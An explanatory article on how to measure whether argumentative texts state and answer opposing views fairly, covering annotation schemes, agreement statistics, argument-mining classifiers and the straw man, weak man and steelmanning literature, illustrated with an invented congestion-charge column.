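# Measuring fair presentation of opposing views in argumentative text

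## What fair presentation of opposing views means and how texts are scored

An argumentative text presents opposing views fairly when it gives accurate and proportionate treatment to positions that conflict with the one its author defends. An argumentative text is any document that gives reasons for or against something in dispute. Student essays and opinion columns do this openly. News reports and encyclopedia entries mostly relay other people's reasons, but their authors can also treat one side unfairly.

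Teachers assess fair presentation of opposing views when they grade essays. Under the State of Alaska's *High School English/Language Arts Standards*, students in grades 9 and 10 (roughly ages 14 to 16) must develop claims and counterclaims "fairly". The Common Core, the model standards that many US states adopted, has the same requirement, and in the full wording reprinted by the publisher Thoughtful Learning, students must also point out the strengths and limitations of both. Newspaper editors check opinion pieces for fairness, and media researchers count how much space each side of a controversy gets. Wikipedia's volunteer editors must give each view attention in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, a rule known as due weight. Builders of training data for language models now label web pages in bulk. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) released over three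 billion document annotations covering 18 properties, including educational value and commercial bias, but not how an author treats the other side.

Judging whether a text is fair involves five questions: whether the author mentions an opposing view, states it faithfully, answers it, gives it the space it deserves, and uses even-handed wording. An author can do well on any one of these and badly on another, as some invented examples about a congestion charge (a fee for driving into a city centre) show.

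| Question | An example that passes | Where the same example fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | "Some residents oppose the charge, the usual dinosaurs." | Wording |
| Faithful statement | "Shopkeepers expect to lose customers who now drive in. The charge should start in May." | Answer |
| Answer | "Opponents want every road to be free for ever. But somebody has to pay for roads." | Faithful statement |
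| Room | A column with four paragraphs for each side, in which all four on the opponents concern their love of big cars | Faithful statement |
| Even-handed wording | "The charge would shorten bus journeys and raise money for the city." | Mention |

Raters also need different knowledge to answer these questions. Anyone who reads closely can tell whether the author mentions and answers an objection, and can usually spot a sneer. To judge whether the author has stated the objection faithfully, a rater must know what opponents actually argue. How much space an opposing view should get depends on facts outside the text, such as how many experts hold the view or how good the evidence for it is. A single mark for fairness does not show which of these judgements produced it, so a student who gets a low mark does not know what to fix.

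### The congestion-charge column

An invented newspaper column shows how the faults combine. Its author wants the city to charge drivers for entering the centre on weekdays. The column contains eight arguments, six for the charge and two against it:

1. Buses would run faster, because fewer cars would block them.
2. Cleaner air would spare children asthma attacks.
3. The fees would pay for new bus routes.
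4. Fewer cars would mean fewer injuries to cyclists and pedestrians.
5. Ambulances would reach patients sooner.
6. Quieter streets would make the centre a better place to live.
7. Against: small shops would lose customers.
8. Against: "opponents think drivers have a right to poison children".

The passage on shops reads: "Owners of small shops fear losing customers who now come by car, and for a shop on thin margins that is a serious worry. But most of their customers already arrive on foot or by bus, and faster buses will bring more." A shopkeeper would recognise the objection, and the author answers it.

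The eighth argument is a straw man, a distorted version of an opponent's argument. It replaces a real objection, that the charge falls hardest on low-paid workers who must drive, such as a hospital cleaner whose shift starts before the first bus. Readers of the column learn that opponents exist but not what they argue, and the author never answers the cleaner's complaint. The word "poison" is an additional fault in the wording.

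Even counting the arguments requires judgment. Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Bias*, define stance balance as the absolute difference between the number of arguments for and against a proposition, so zero means an even split. The column scores 4 if the rater counts the eighth argument as one against the charge, and 5 if the rater leaves it out because opponents never made it. Whether two objections in eight are too few depends on how much weight the objections deserve, which the score doesn't measure.

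### Counterargument, refutation and concession

A counterargument is a reason given in a text against the author's position. A refutation is the author's answer to it. A concession is an admission that the counterargument has some merit, whether or not a refutation follows. In the column's passage on shops, the fear of lost customers is the counterargument, "that is a serious worry" is the concession, and the sentence beginning "But" is the refutation.

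Azar (1998), in *Refuting Counter-Arguments In Written Essays*, collected about 130 refutations from a book of essays on affirmative action and found two basic ways of refuting. In a denial, the writer rejects the counterargument ("shops will not lose customers"). In a concession, as Azar uses the word, the writer accepts the counterargument as true but rejects the conclusion opponents draw from it ("shops will lose some customers, but the air will be cleaner"). By far the most common refutation in the book was a concession in which the writer gave a stronger opposing reason and left readers to infer that it outweighed the admitted point. Azar found only one real instance of a writer admitting a point and then stating outright that it was no reason to change course, and attributed this to academic politeness. The refutations all come from one book, written mostly by academics, so newspaper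 columnists may well be blunter.

The word "although" does not guarantee a concession. In "Although many shopkeepers believe that trade will suffer, they are mistaken," the writer admits only that many shopkeepers believe it. Azar classes such sentences as denials, and a rater who relies on connecting words alone would wrongly count them as concessions.

The labelling instructions for opinion pieces in *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) distinguish the three acts paragraph by paragraph. A paragraph is a "counterclaim" if it sets out an opposing position without taking a stand against it, a "rebuttal" if it argues against a specific claim that the essay treats as the other side, and a "concession" if it grants that an opposing concern has real force. A paragraph can be both a rebuttal and a concession, as the passage on shops would be. The instructions do not count criticism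 of a rival theory as rebuttal when it is part of building the writer's own case. Without that restriction, almost any contrast would look like engagement with an opponent.

Datasets define "rebuttal" differently, so counts of rebuttals from two corpora can measure different things. In *The persuasive essays for rating, selecting, and understanding argumentative and discourse elements* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2022), a corpus of over 25,000 US school essays, a rebuttal is the author's claim refuting a counterclaim. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin in using "rebuttal" for the opposing view itself, and calls the author's answer a "refutation".

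### Two kinds of one-sidedness

Argumentation theorists have a separate literature on texts that ignore the other side. Douglas Walton's *One-Sided Arguments* (1999) equates a biased argument with a one-sided one, in which the arguer keeps supporting one position and rejecting whatever the opposing side offers. In a balanced argument, the arguer considers the arguments on both sides and then judges which side has the stronger case.

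Jan Albert van Laar distinguished two meanings of "side" in *One-sided arguments*, a conference paper (van Laar, 2005), and again in a 2007 *Synthese* article of the same title. A side can be a position opposed to another position or an aspect of the subject, so an arguer can be one-sided by leaving out the arguments for a position or by leaving out an aspect. A text with four arguments for the congestion charge and four against, all about traffic speed, has a perfect stance balance of zero but leaves out air quality and the cost to people on low incomes. The column is one-sided in both senses. It leans six to two, and the author garbled the only objection that concerned low-paid workers, so that aspect is missing from the discussion.

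Van Laar also argued that the two faults coincide when an arguer faces one particular opponent. Each neglected aspect corresponds to a critical question the opponent could raise, so an arguer who skips the aspect has also failed to deal with the opponent. On this account, an argument is one-sided at a given point in a discussion if the opponent can still challenge one of its reasons or the step from a reason to its conclusion, or if the arguer has not answered an earlier challenge with support.

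By that standard many arguments are one-sided, but van Laar did not think they were all faulty. Nobody can deal with every possible objection, and we often expect an advocate to put one side of a case. An arguer commits the fallacy by presenting a one-sided argument as though it had settled the matter. Van Laar's example is the US administration's claim in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, with thousands of seized metal tubes as supposedly irrefutable evidence. Nuclear scientists doubted that the tubes suited uranium centrifuges. An arguer who cites the tubes and concludes "so it is fully clear by now" claims victory while the opponent can still ask whether Iraq shipped the tubes for centrifuges, and whether that would prove a weapons programme.

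Under this definition, whether an argument is one-sided depends on what its audience already accepts, so a column could be complete for one readership and one-sided for another. A rater therefore needs some idea of what the opponents believe before scoring the text. Van Laar also acknowledged that balance involves more than answering every objection. An arguer who admits the other side's strong points seems more balanced than one who only rebuts, but the formal model doesn't represent such admissions or distinguish a perfunctory refutation from an open-minded one.

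Presenting two sides may not be enough for balance, because an author can refute an implausible rival view while ignoring a plausible one. *The One-Sidedness Fallacy*, a teaching handout from Earlham College, recommends "many-sidedness" for this reason. It adds that readers need the best case for each side, since it is easy to find something to say for almost any thesis.

### Agreement and accuracy

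These scores depend on human judgement, so researchers check whether different raters agree. They then compare programs' labels with the raters'. To illustrate the usual statistics, suppose an editor and a program each label 100 columns according to whether the author answers an opposing argument.

| | Program: yes | Program: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor: yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Editor: no | 20 | 40 | 60 |
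| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 columns (30 + 40). Some of that agreement would arise by luck. The editor answers yes 40% of the time and the program 50%, so if both guessed at those rates they would both answer yes on 20% of columns (0.4 × 0.5) and both no on 30% (0.6 × 0.5), which makes 50% agreement by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the raters actually cover:

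kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from all the raters' labels pooled together. Here that gives 1 − 0.30/0.497, or about 0.40 again. Researchers often prefer alpha when some raters have skipped some texts, or when the labels form a scale and small disagreements should count less than large ones.

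If the editor's verdicts are treated as correct, the same table also gives the program's precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged columns that the program was right to flag (30 of 50, or 0.60). Recall is the share of true cases that the program flagged (30 of 40, or 0.75). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a program cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

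Raw agreement can overstate or understate how reliable raters are, depending on the labels. In *Recognizing the Absence of Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2016) had three annotators mark 80 student essays, then used the marks to determine whether each essay contained any opposing argument. The annotators agreed 90% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was lower, with a kappa of 0.786 and an alpha of 0.787. With two possible labels, and about 62% of essays in the full corpus containing no opposing argument, chance alone would produce roughly 53% agreement. Kim and colleagues compared one author's labels with a language model's on 20 opinion essays, using five degrees of support or opposition. Agreement was 70% and kappa 0.625, which implies a chance level of only 20%. The two studies differ by 0.20 in raw agreement and 0.16 in kappa, though with 20 essays,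 changing a single label can move raw agreement by five percentage points.

Accuracy misleads in a similar way. In Stab and Gurevych's full corpus of 402 essays, a program that always answers "no opposing argument" is right 62.4% of the time, but it never finds an essay that has one, so its F1 on those essays is zero.

There is no settled rule for how much agreement is enough. Klaus Krippendorff proposed 0.80 as the threshold for good reliability, but labels for opposing arguments can fall far below that. When three annotators marked up web comments and forum posts for Habernal and Gurevych, alpha was 0.59 for the author's main claim, 0.69 for the supporting reasons, 0.37 for opposing views and 0.08 for the author's answers to them. This version of alpha is strict because it also requires annotators to agree on where each passage begins and ends. But the annotators also disagreed about the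 labels themselves. Across all the documents in that comparison, when one annotator labelled a word as part of an answer to an opposing view, another gave it the same label only 13% of the time and marked it as outside the argument 40% of the time.

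## Finding out whether a text states and answers opposing arguments

The two ways to look for opposing arguments in a text are parsing and document classification. Parsing means marking every claim and reason, working out which of them support or attack which others, and then picking out the ones that go against the author. Document classification only sorts whole texts by whether they contain an opposing argument. Parsing gives far more detail, but in a direct comparison on student essays it was worse at detecting whether an essay contained an opposing argument.

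### Parsing a text into claims and reasons

The parser in Stab and Gurevych's *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) works in five steps.

1. Find the argumentative passages. The program marks where each claim or reason begins and ends, and discards the rest, which makes up about a third of the words in a typical essay.
2. Give each passage a type. A "major claim" is the author's position on the topic, a "claim" is the central point of one argument, and a "premise" is a reason that bears on a claim or on another premise.
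3. Take every pair of passages in the same paragraph and decide whether one is a reason bearing on the other.
4. Combine the links into a tree. Steps 2 and 3 can contradict each other, and step 3 alone left 37.1% of premises attached to nothing.
5. Label each claim and premise as supporting or attacking.

In step 4, the program gives every possible link from passage *i* to passage *j* a weight:

weight(i, j) = ½ · linked(i, j) + ¼ · [score(j) − score(i)] + ¼ · claim(j)

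Here linked(i, j) is 1 if step 3 found that link and 0 otherwise, and claim(j) is 1 if step 2 classified *j* as a claim. The score is higher for passages that have many links pointing to them and few pointing from them, as claims usually do. The program then picks the set of links with the highest total weight such that no passage points to more than one other and the links form no loops.

Human annotators produced the program's training labels by following a 31-page guide. They had to read the whole essay and identify the author's stance before marking anything, because Stab and Gurevych had found earlier that this improved agreement between annotators.

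A sample essay in favour of cloning shows the result. One paragraph begins "Admittedly, cloning could be misused for military purposes" and gives the example of genetically engineered soldiers. The author then replies that such misuse is very unlikely because countries share moral values. The military worry is a claim "against" the author's position, and the example of soldiers is a premise that supports it. The reply attacks the worry, and the point about shared values supports the reply.

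A passage's link type does not always show which side it supports. A reader can find the side by following the passage's links up to the major claim and counting the attacks, treating an "against" claim as one attack. An odd number puts the passage on the opponents' side, and an even number puts it on the author's. The passage about soldiers has a support link but counts against cloning because the total is one attack, while the reply has an attack link but defends cloning because the total is two.

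Once each passage has been assigned to a side, a refutation is a passage on the author's side that attacks one on the opponents' side. A counterargument is unanswered if nothing attacks it or the reasons supporting it. However, the parser only links passages within the same paragraph, so it misses answers that come in a later one.

The 402 essays contain few attacks. Of their 1,506 claims, 278 oppose the author's position, and there are 219 attack links compared with 3,613 support links. Annotators agreed on the attack links about as well as on the support links (kappa 0.74 and 0.71), but they often overlooked the shortest concessions. In a sentence such as "Although the charge will annoy some drivers, it is worth having", they tended to label the whole sentence as a claim without marking the first half separately.

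### Classifying the whole document

Work on document classification starts with a study in which Stab and Gurevych reduced the labels on the same 402 essays to whether each essay contains any opposing argument. In 62.4% of the essays, there is none. Stab and Gurevych ignored where the arguments are because a teacher doesn't need that information to tell a student that an essay has no opposing argument, although the teacher would need it to comment on one.

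They trained a standard classifier, a support vector machine, on three kinds of evidence:

- the individual words in the essay;
- the grammatical patterns of its sentences;
- 47 phrases that signal opposition, in groups for concession, conflict, dismissal, emphasis and replacement. The program also recorded whether a phrase came in the body of the essay or in its introduction or conclusion.

The words and the opposition phrases helped most. Measures of positive or negative sentiment did no better on their own than always answering "no".

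| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no opposing argument" | 62.4% | 0.38 |
| Answer "yes" if the essay contains "Admittedly" or "argue that" | 71.1% | 0.68 |
| Trained classifier | 75.6% | 0.73 |
| Human annotators, on 80 essays | 90.0% | 0.89 |

Stab and Gurevych calculated macro F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, each averaged over the two classes, so a method cannot score well by ignoring one class. The two-phrase rule achieves about two thirds of the trained classifier's improvement over always answering "no". They found the phrases by ranking word sequences by how informative they were about the answer, so the rule suits essays of this kind and may do worse elsewhere.

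The rule would wrongly report no opposing argument in the congestion-charge column, which contains neither phrase, although the author states and answers the shopkeepers' objection. If the author changed "opponents think" to "opponents argue that drivers have a right to poison children", the column would pass because of its straw man.

The trained classifier relied on the same kind of signal and failed in the same way. Stab and Gurevych repeated the experiment 100 times with different divisions of the essays and examined the essays that the classifier got wrong every time. In 29 of them, it missed the opposing arguments because no signal word introduced them. In 14 others, it found opposing arguments where there were none, mostly because a word like "but" was used in another sense, as in "cycling is not only quick but healthy".

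On a shared set of test essays, the document classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.71 and the parser 0.65. The parser detects an opposing argument in several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make it miss the argument.

Both programs are ten years old, but linking passages is still the weak step. In *Towards Robust Argumentative Essay Understanding via TIDE*, Yin, Ren and colleagues (2026) prompted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to parse the same collection of essays, using criteria the model had drafted and revised from examples. Its macro F1 was 0.83 for naming the type of each passage but 0.44 for finding and labelling the links, even though it received the correct types in advance. On a set of Chinese student essays with 14 kinds of link, its macro F1 for links was 0.15.

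Document classification is therefore better for screening, such as flagging essays with no opposing argument so that students can add one. Parsing is better when somebody needs the objection itself, whether to compare it with what opponents really say, to see if the author answers it, or to measure how much space it gets. A compromise is to label each sentence without linking the sentences to each other. This shows where the objections and answers are, but not which answer belongs to which objection.

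### How often writers mention the other side

Web writers ignore the other side more often than these students did. Habernal and Gurevych labelled 340 comments, forum posts, blog posts and articles on education, and 85% of them did not consider an opposing side. 8% presented an opposing view, which they call a "rebuttal", and 4% went on to answer it. Another 4%, mainly blog posts, took no side and gave arguments for both. Most of the texts are short comments, and unlike many of the essay writers, the people who wrote them were not preparing for a language test.

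The web texts were also harder to label. The annotators' alpha for opposing views in the blog posts and articles was 0.01, practically chance level. Habernal and Gurevych think their scheme suits short comments better than longer pieces, where much of the writing is storytelling, reported speech or rhetoric with no clear place in an argument. Such labels may therefore be unreliable for newspaper columns too.

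Much of the recent work uses PERSUADE, a corpus of 25,996 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, on 15 topics. Annotators divided each essay into segments and labeled each segment as a lead, position, claim, counterclaim, rebuttal, evidence or concluding statement. A counterclaim gives a reason against the author's position or refutes another claim, and a rebuttal is the author's answer to a counterclaim.

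Counterclaims and rebuttals are the rarest labels. Ormerod (2025) reports in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* that the share of counterclaims ranges from 2.1% in grade 6 to 5.3% in grade 11, and the share of rebuttals from 1.5% to 4.3%. Ormerod points out that state standards only introduce counterarguments in grade 8, so a sixth grader who leaves them out may be doing what the teacher asked.

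### The congestion-charge column, labelled

The table shows how an annotator might label the column under the three schemes.

| Passage | Essay parser | PERSUADE | Web texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city should charge drivers for entering the centre on weekdays. | Major claim | Position | Claim |
| Buses would run faster, | Claim, for | Claim | Premise |
| because fewer cars would block them. | Premise, supports the bus claim | Evidence | Premise |
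| Each of the next five sentences, on air, bus routes, injuries, ambulances and quiet | Claim, for | Claim | Premise |
| Owners of small shops fear losing customers who now come by car, | Claim, against | Counterclaim | Rebuttal |
| and for a shop on thin margins that is a serious worry. | Premise, supports the shopkeepers' claim | Counterclaim | Rebuttal |
| But most of their customers already arrive on foot or by bus, | Premise, attacks the shopkeepers' claim | Rebuttal | Refutation |
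| and faster buses will bring more. | Premise, attacks the shopkeepers' claim | Rebuttal | Refutation |
| Opponents think drivers have a right to poison children. | Claim, against | Counterclaim | Rebuttal |

None of the schemes has a label for a concession, so they count the author's admission that the shopkeepers have "a serious worry" as part of the counterargument. A column that grants the point would get the same labels as one that only reports it.

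The last sentence also counts as an opposing argument under all three schemes, since annotators label what a passage does in the text and don't check whether any opponent would say it. The parser would report two opposing claims, one answered and one not. The hospital cleaner's objection, which the author should have answered, gets no label because the text doesn't include it.

### Why rare labels score worse

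Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ArguLens*, fine-tuned a small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to label single sentences from PERSUADE. They used four labels and tested the program on 12,000 sentences from essays that it had not seen. Accuracy was 82.6%, but the scores for the separate labels differ widely:

| Label | Test sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 7,186 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
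| Claim | 4,209 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Rebuttal | 262 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Counterclaim | 343 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Recall is not much lower for the rare labels. The program finds about three quarters of the counterclaims, but half of the sentences it flags as counterclaims are something else. Of the 521 it flagged, 261 were counterclaims, 171 were evidence, 81 were claims and 8 were rebuttals. It flagged only 2.4% of the evidence sentences, but evidence sentences outnumber counterclaims 21 to 1, so they produced about two false alarms for every three counterclaims it correctly found.

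The same program's precision would change with the proportion of counterclaims in the test set. The program flags 76% of counterclaims and 2.2% of other sentences. If half of the test sentences were counterclaims, those rates would give a precision of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.85.

The training method added to the false alarms. Wang and colleagues trained their program on 25,000 sentences of each label, which made counterclaims as common as evidence in the training data. This helps a program detect rare labels but also makes it apply them too often. Habernal and Gurevych's program instead missed most opposing views and answers, which made up about 3.4% of its examples. It recognised at most 11% of the sentences in opposing views and 4% of those in answers. The annotators only reached F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.50 on these labels, so some of the program's errors may reflect doubtful labels.

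False alarms also make a sentence labeller a poor tool for deciding whether an essay contains any counterclaim. If the 2.2% error rate applied to each sentence independently, the program would wrongly flag at least one sentence in about 36% of 20-sentence essays with no counterclaim. Real errors probably cluster in certain essays, which would lower the figure, but a single flagged sentence is still not enough to conclude that an author considered the other side.

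Ormerod reports much higher scores on PERSUADE, with an F1 of 0.82 for counterclaims and 0.83 for rebuttals. Ormerod's program labels segments of any length, and a predicted segment matches a human-labeled one if more than half of it overlaps. A wrong label counts as a false positive only if the segment matches a human-labeled one with a different label, so this scoring is more lenient than checking every sentence. We therefore can't tell from the two sets of scores which program is better.

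### Mistaking a concession for the author's position

All of these labels depend on which side the author is on. A program that gets the side wrong will treat the author's own arguments as opposing arguments, and concessions make this mistake more likely.

Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, tested whether 12 language models could identify which side most of the arguments in a paragraph took. They used 500 paragraphs, each made up of several arguments about one topic. GPT-4o was the most accurate model, at 76.4%, compared with 85.6% for humans. Thirty-four paragraphs were misclassified by all 12 models, and 20 of those contained arguments that conceded a point to one side and then argued for the other. In some paragraphs on legalising cannabis, for example, the arguments began with health risks or high taxes and then made a strong case for legalisation. Models often classed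 these paragraphs as opposed to it.

The figure of 20 in 34 would mean more if we knew how common such concessions were in the paragraphs that the models got right. GPT-4o also wrote the arguments, by expanding entries from a debate website in the style of Reddit comments, and it may favour openings such as "While it's true that...". The models are several generations old, so current ones may make the mistake less often. It is still worth testing for, because a program that mistook the shopkeepers' fear for the columnist's own view would count six arguments as opposing the author when none of them does.

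One precaution is to have the program read the whole text and state the author's position before it labels anything else, as the human annotators did.

### Objections in name only

Even a perfect detector of opposing arguments would pass some authors who barely engage with the other side. For *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues, 2025), trained coders used a five-level scale to rate 500 PERSUADE essays on six skills, including the use of counterarguments.

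| Level | Essays |
|---|---|
| Not applicable (no counterargument) | 231 |
| Below emerging (only a vague one, such as "others may disagree") | 113 |
| Emerging | 62 |
| Expanding | 77 |
| Exemplifying | 17 |

A yes-or-no detector that accepted vague objections would pass 269 of these essays, 42% of which are at the "below emerging" level. Only 17 essays reached the top level.

Suppose the congestion-charge columnist had written, "Admittedly, some people will disagree. But the case for the charge is overwhelming." This would pass the two-phrase rule, and a sentence labeller could reasonably find a counterclaim and a rebuttal in it. But the passage doesn't state any objection, and its second sentence could be used in reply to any objection.

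An author can also state a specific objection without answering it, as in the earlier example: "Shopkeepers expect to lose customers who now drive in. The charge should start in May." Document classification counts this as a pass. Sentence labels reveal the missing answer only if the author has answered no other objection. ArguLens, for instance, includes a yes-or-no measure of whether an essay contains both a counterclaim and a rebuttal, so an author who raises three objections and answers only the easiest gets the same "yes" as one who answers all three. Checking each objection requires linking it to its answer, which is difficult for parsers.

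Some answers to opposing arguments have little substance. One forum writer in Habernal and Gurevych's collection, arguing against homeschooling, admits that many homeschooled children do fine and replies "but that hasn't been my experience". The annotators were right to label this as a refutation, since the writer offers it in reply to the opposing view. Judging whether the reply is good is a separate task, and people agree less about quality. Human ratings of how effective each PERSUADE segment is had a kappa of only 0.32, so Ormerod left them out.

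Peczuh and colleagues' coders did better, with an alpha of 0.70 on counterarguments after two rounds of practice. They worked from descriptions of each level and rated each essay as a whole. The study's best program, a fine-tuned version of the open model Llama 3.1 8B, reached an alpha of only 0.32 on the same skill. Its accuracy was 47%, while always answering "not applicable" would be right for 46% of the 500 essays. The program was trained on only about 350 essays, of which about 12 would have been at the top level.

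## Telling a fair restatement from a straw man

After finding an opposing argument in a text, a rater has to compare it with what opponents actually say, because the labels used to find the argument don't show whether anyone holds it.

According to *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (Oswald and Lewiński, 2014), in a textbook straw man a writer both misrepresents a position and uses the misrepresentation to refute it. A rater scoring faithfulness needs to look only for the misrepresentation. The congestion-charge columnist misreports opponents by saying they believe in a "right to poison children", even though the columnist never argues against such a right.

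### Distortion, selection and invention

An author can misrepresent the other side by distorting an argument, and Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, added a second way, which is choosing a weak opponent to criticise. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, summarises the first form as misrepresenting the strength of a specific argument and the second as misrepresenting the state of the whole debate. Scott Aikin and John Casey added a third form in 2011, inventing an opposing argument. Their later conference paper, *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), includes an example of each form.

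Their example of distortion is an exchange about academic hiring. Philo reports that many people want the American Philosophical Association to amend its job interviews because they are expensive and stressful. Sophia answers that "completely abandoning the system" would be undesirable, so the association should reject the suggestions. But nobody suggested abandoning it. Because Sophia's version sounds reasonable, a rater looking only for caricatures would miss the change from "amend" to "abandon".

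A weak man is a real but weak argument that an author treats as the best the other side has. Aikin and Casey illustrate it with locavorism, the movement for eating locally grown food. A supporter gives three reasons: local farming needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, the food travels a shorter distance, and the money supports local farms. A critic replies that the fuel savings from transport are tiny and calls the movement ludicrous. The critic may be right about transport, but hasn't answered the other two reasons.

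Checking only for accuracy will miss a weak man. Suppose the congestion-charge columnist quoted a real letter to the newspaper: "I have driven into town for thirty years and I'm not stopping now." A fact-checker would find the letter and approve the quotation. But readers tend to assume that an author has answered the best opposing argument, so if the columnist answered only this letter, that would suggest opponents have no reason beyond habit. To catch the fault, a rater must know which other arguments the columnist could have quoted.

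A hollow man is an argument or opponent that the author has made up. Aikin and Casey give the example of a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* column in which Peggy Noonan wrote that "some left-wing men" think their support for abortion rights entitles them to insult women in public life. Noonan wrote out the men's supposed thoughts in the first person but named nobody who had them. Aikin and Casey regard phrases such as "some say" as a common sign of a hollow man, because they don't identify the opponent. But the sign is unreliable, since US presidents traditionally leave real opponents unnamed in State of the Union addresses.

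### When a weak version does no harm

Aikin and Casey don't think these moves are always fallacious. A music teacher who tells a student "it sounds like a tortured cat" is exaggerating to make the student notice poor intonation. Logic textbooks contain many arguments that few sensible people would make, because the exercises are about the form of an argument and aren't meant to represent anyone's actual view.

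They also describe a harmless weak man. Brad says he has heard many arguments against gay marriage. Angelina picks a particularly bad one, from a blogger who wrote that if gay people could marry, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. She doesn't suggest that the other arguments are equally bad, and dealing with this one leaves more time for the rest.

Aikin and Casey argue that a straw man is a fallacy because the arguer uses a weak version of the opposing view to close the discussion too early and to make opponents look unworthy of a hearing. Van Laar similarly faults one-sided arguers for claiming to have settled the matter.

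A rater should record how faithful the restatement is separately from what the author concludes after refuting it. An author who refutes the box turtle argument against gay marriage may fairly conclude that this argument fails, but not that there is no case against gay marriage. Authors often leave the broader conclusion unstated, so the rater also needs to check whether the text mentions that better arguments exist.

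### From charity to steelmanning

*Steelmanning*, a page on the reasoning forum LessWrong, defines the term as constructing the strongest possible version of a view. The earliest use found for Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) was in an October 2012 essay on statistics by Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. Several older, related practices set different standards for a restatement.

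Under the principle of charity, an interpreter should prefer a reading that makes a speaker's statements true or reasonable. The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle in the late 1950s while discussing how to work out whom a speaker means by a name such as "Caesar". In an argument, it helps resolve ambiguity. If a shopkeeper writes that the charge "will kill the centre", a charitable reader takes this to be about trade. Steelmanning goes further, because the writer can add evidence or replace a bad premise with a better one.

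Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, set a test that depends on the opponent. In a 1960 book he proposed that each side in a debate should state the other's position to the other's satisfaction, an idea he took from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later turned Rapoport's advice into four rules, which The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reprints:

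1. Restate the other person's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that they thank you and wish they had put it that way.
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that are not widely accepted.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

Only rule 1 concerns faithfulness, and it requires more than Rapoport did. An opponent can be satisfied with a plain summary without wishing they had written it. Dennett thought generous reading could also help a critic. LSE's *Fair comment in academia* (2017) quotes him as saying that a heroic but failed search for a defensible interpretation can be more devastating than an angry attack.

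Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that people in scientific and philosophical debates almost never follow Dennett's rule 1, and that it may not always be worth the effort. But he finds it very useful when they do, because it saves time for readers trying to form a first impression of a debate.

### The ideological Turing test

In a 2011 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to measure how well people understand their opponents. He was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan called it the ideological Turing test, after the test in which a computer tries to pass for a human. A person passes by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it do.

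Caplan proposed a test in which he would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room and pretend to be one of them. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians.

Raters could adapt this method for documents by mixing the author's restatement of an argument with five versions written by the author's opponents, then asking other opponents which one an outsider wrote. If the judges couldn't tell, about one in six would pick the author's version by chance, or five out of 30.

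The judges must hold the view in question. A commenter on Caplan's post suspected that a liberal pretending to be a conservative would fool fellow liberals more easily than conservatives. Style can also give an author away. In *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan expects he would struggle to answer questions about current events or imitate a political mood, even if he could reproduce the arguments. The six statements should therefore be similar in length and tone.

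A weak man can pass this test, since some opponents really make the argument. The judges also need to say whether the argument is one of the better reasons for the opponents' view. The letter about thirty years of driving would pass as a real opponent's statement but score badly on that second question.

### Can a restatement be too generous?

Aikin and Casey use the term "iron man" for an argument that a writer has made stronger than the opponent's version. They see good reasons to strengthen an argument, since a strong opponent is the best test of a view and people who express themselves badly may still deserve a hearing. But they argue that an iron man can be as misleading as a straw man.

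One of their cases is a 2012 television interview in which Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor about Ronald Reagan's tax increases. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him by arguing that Reagan's tax cuts outweighed the increases and that the top income tax rate fell from 70% to 28%. This claim is easier to defend than Cantor's denial, but it is a different claim. By presenting it as Cantor's view, the blogger made Stahl's accurate correction look like a mistake, and so created a straw man of her position by strengthening his.

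Aikin and Casey also object to improving an argument when it is unlikely to be relevant or successful, when it would take time from more important issues, or when its author would respond with more bad arguments. These are reasons to give an argument less space, but they don't affect whether a restatement of it is faithful.

In the LessWrong post *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Bensinger (2022) calls steelmanning a useful skill but doesn't think it should be standard in most arguments. One commenter says it can go wrong when someone finds an opponent's claim implausible and replaces it with a similar claim they find more plausible. The commenter thinks that making this a general rule interferes with understanding, particularly when the opponent's view rests on unfamiliar assumptions.

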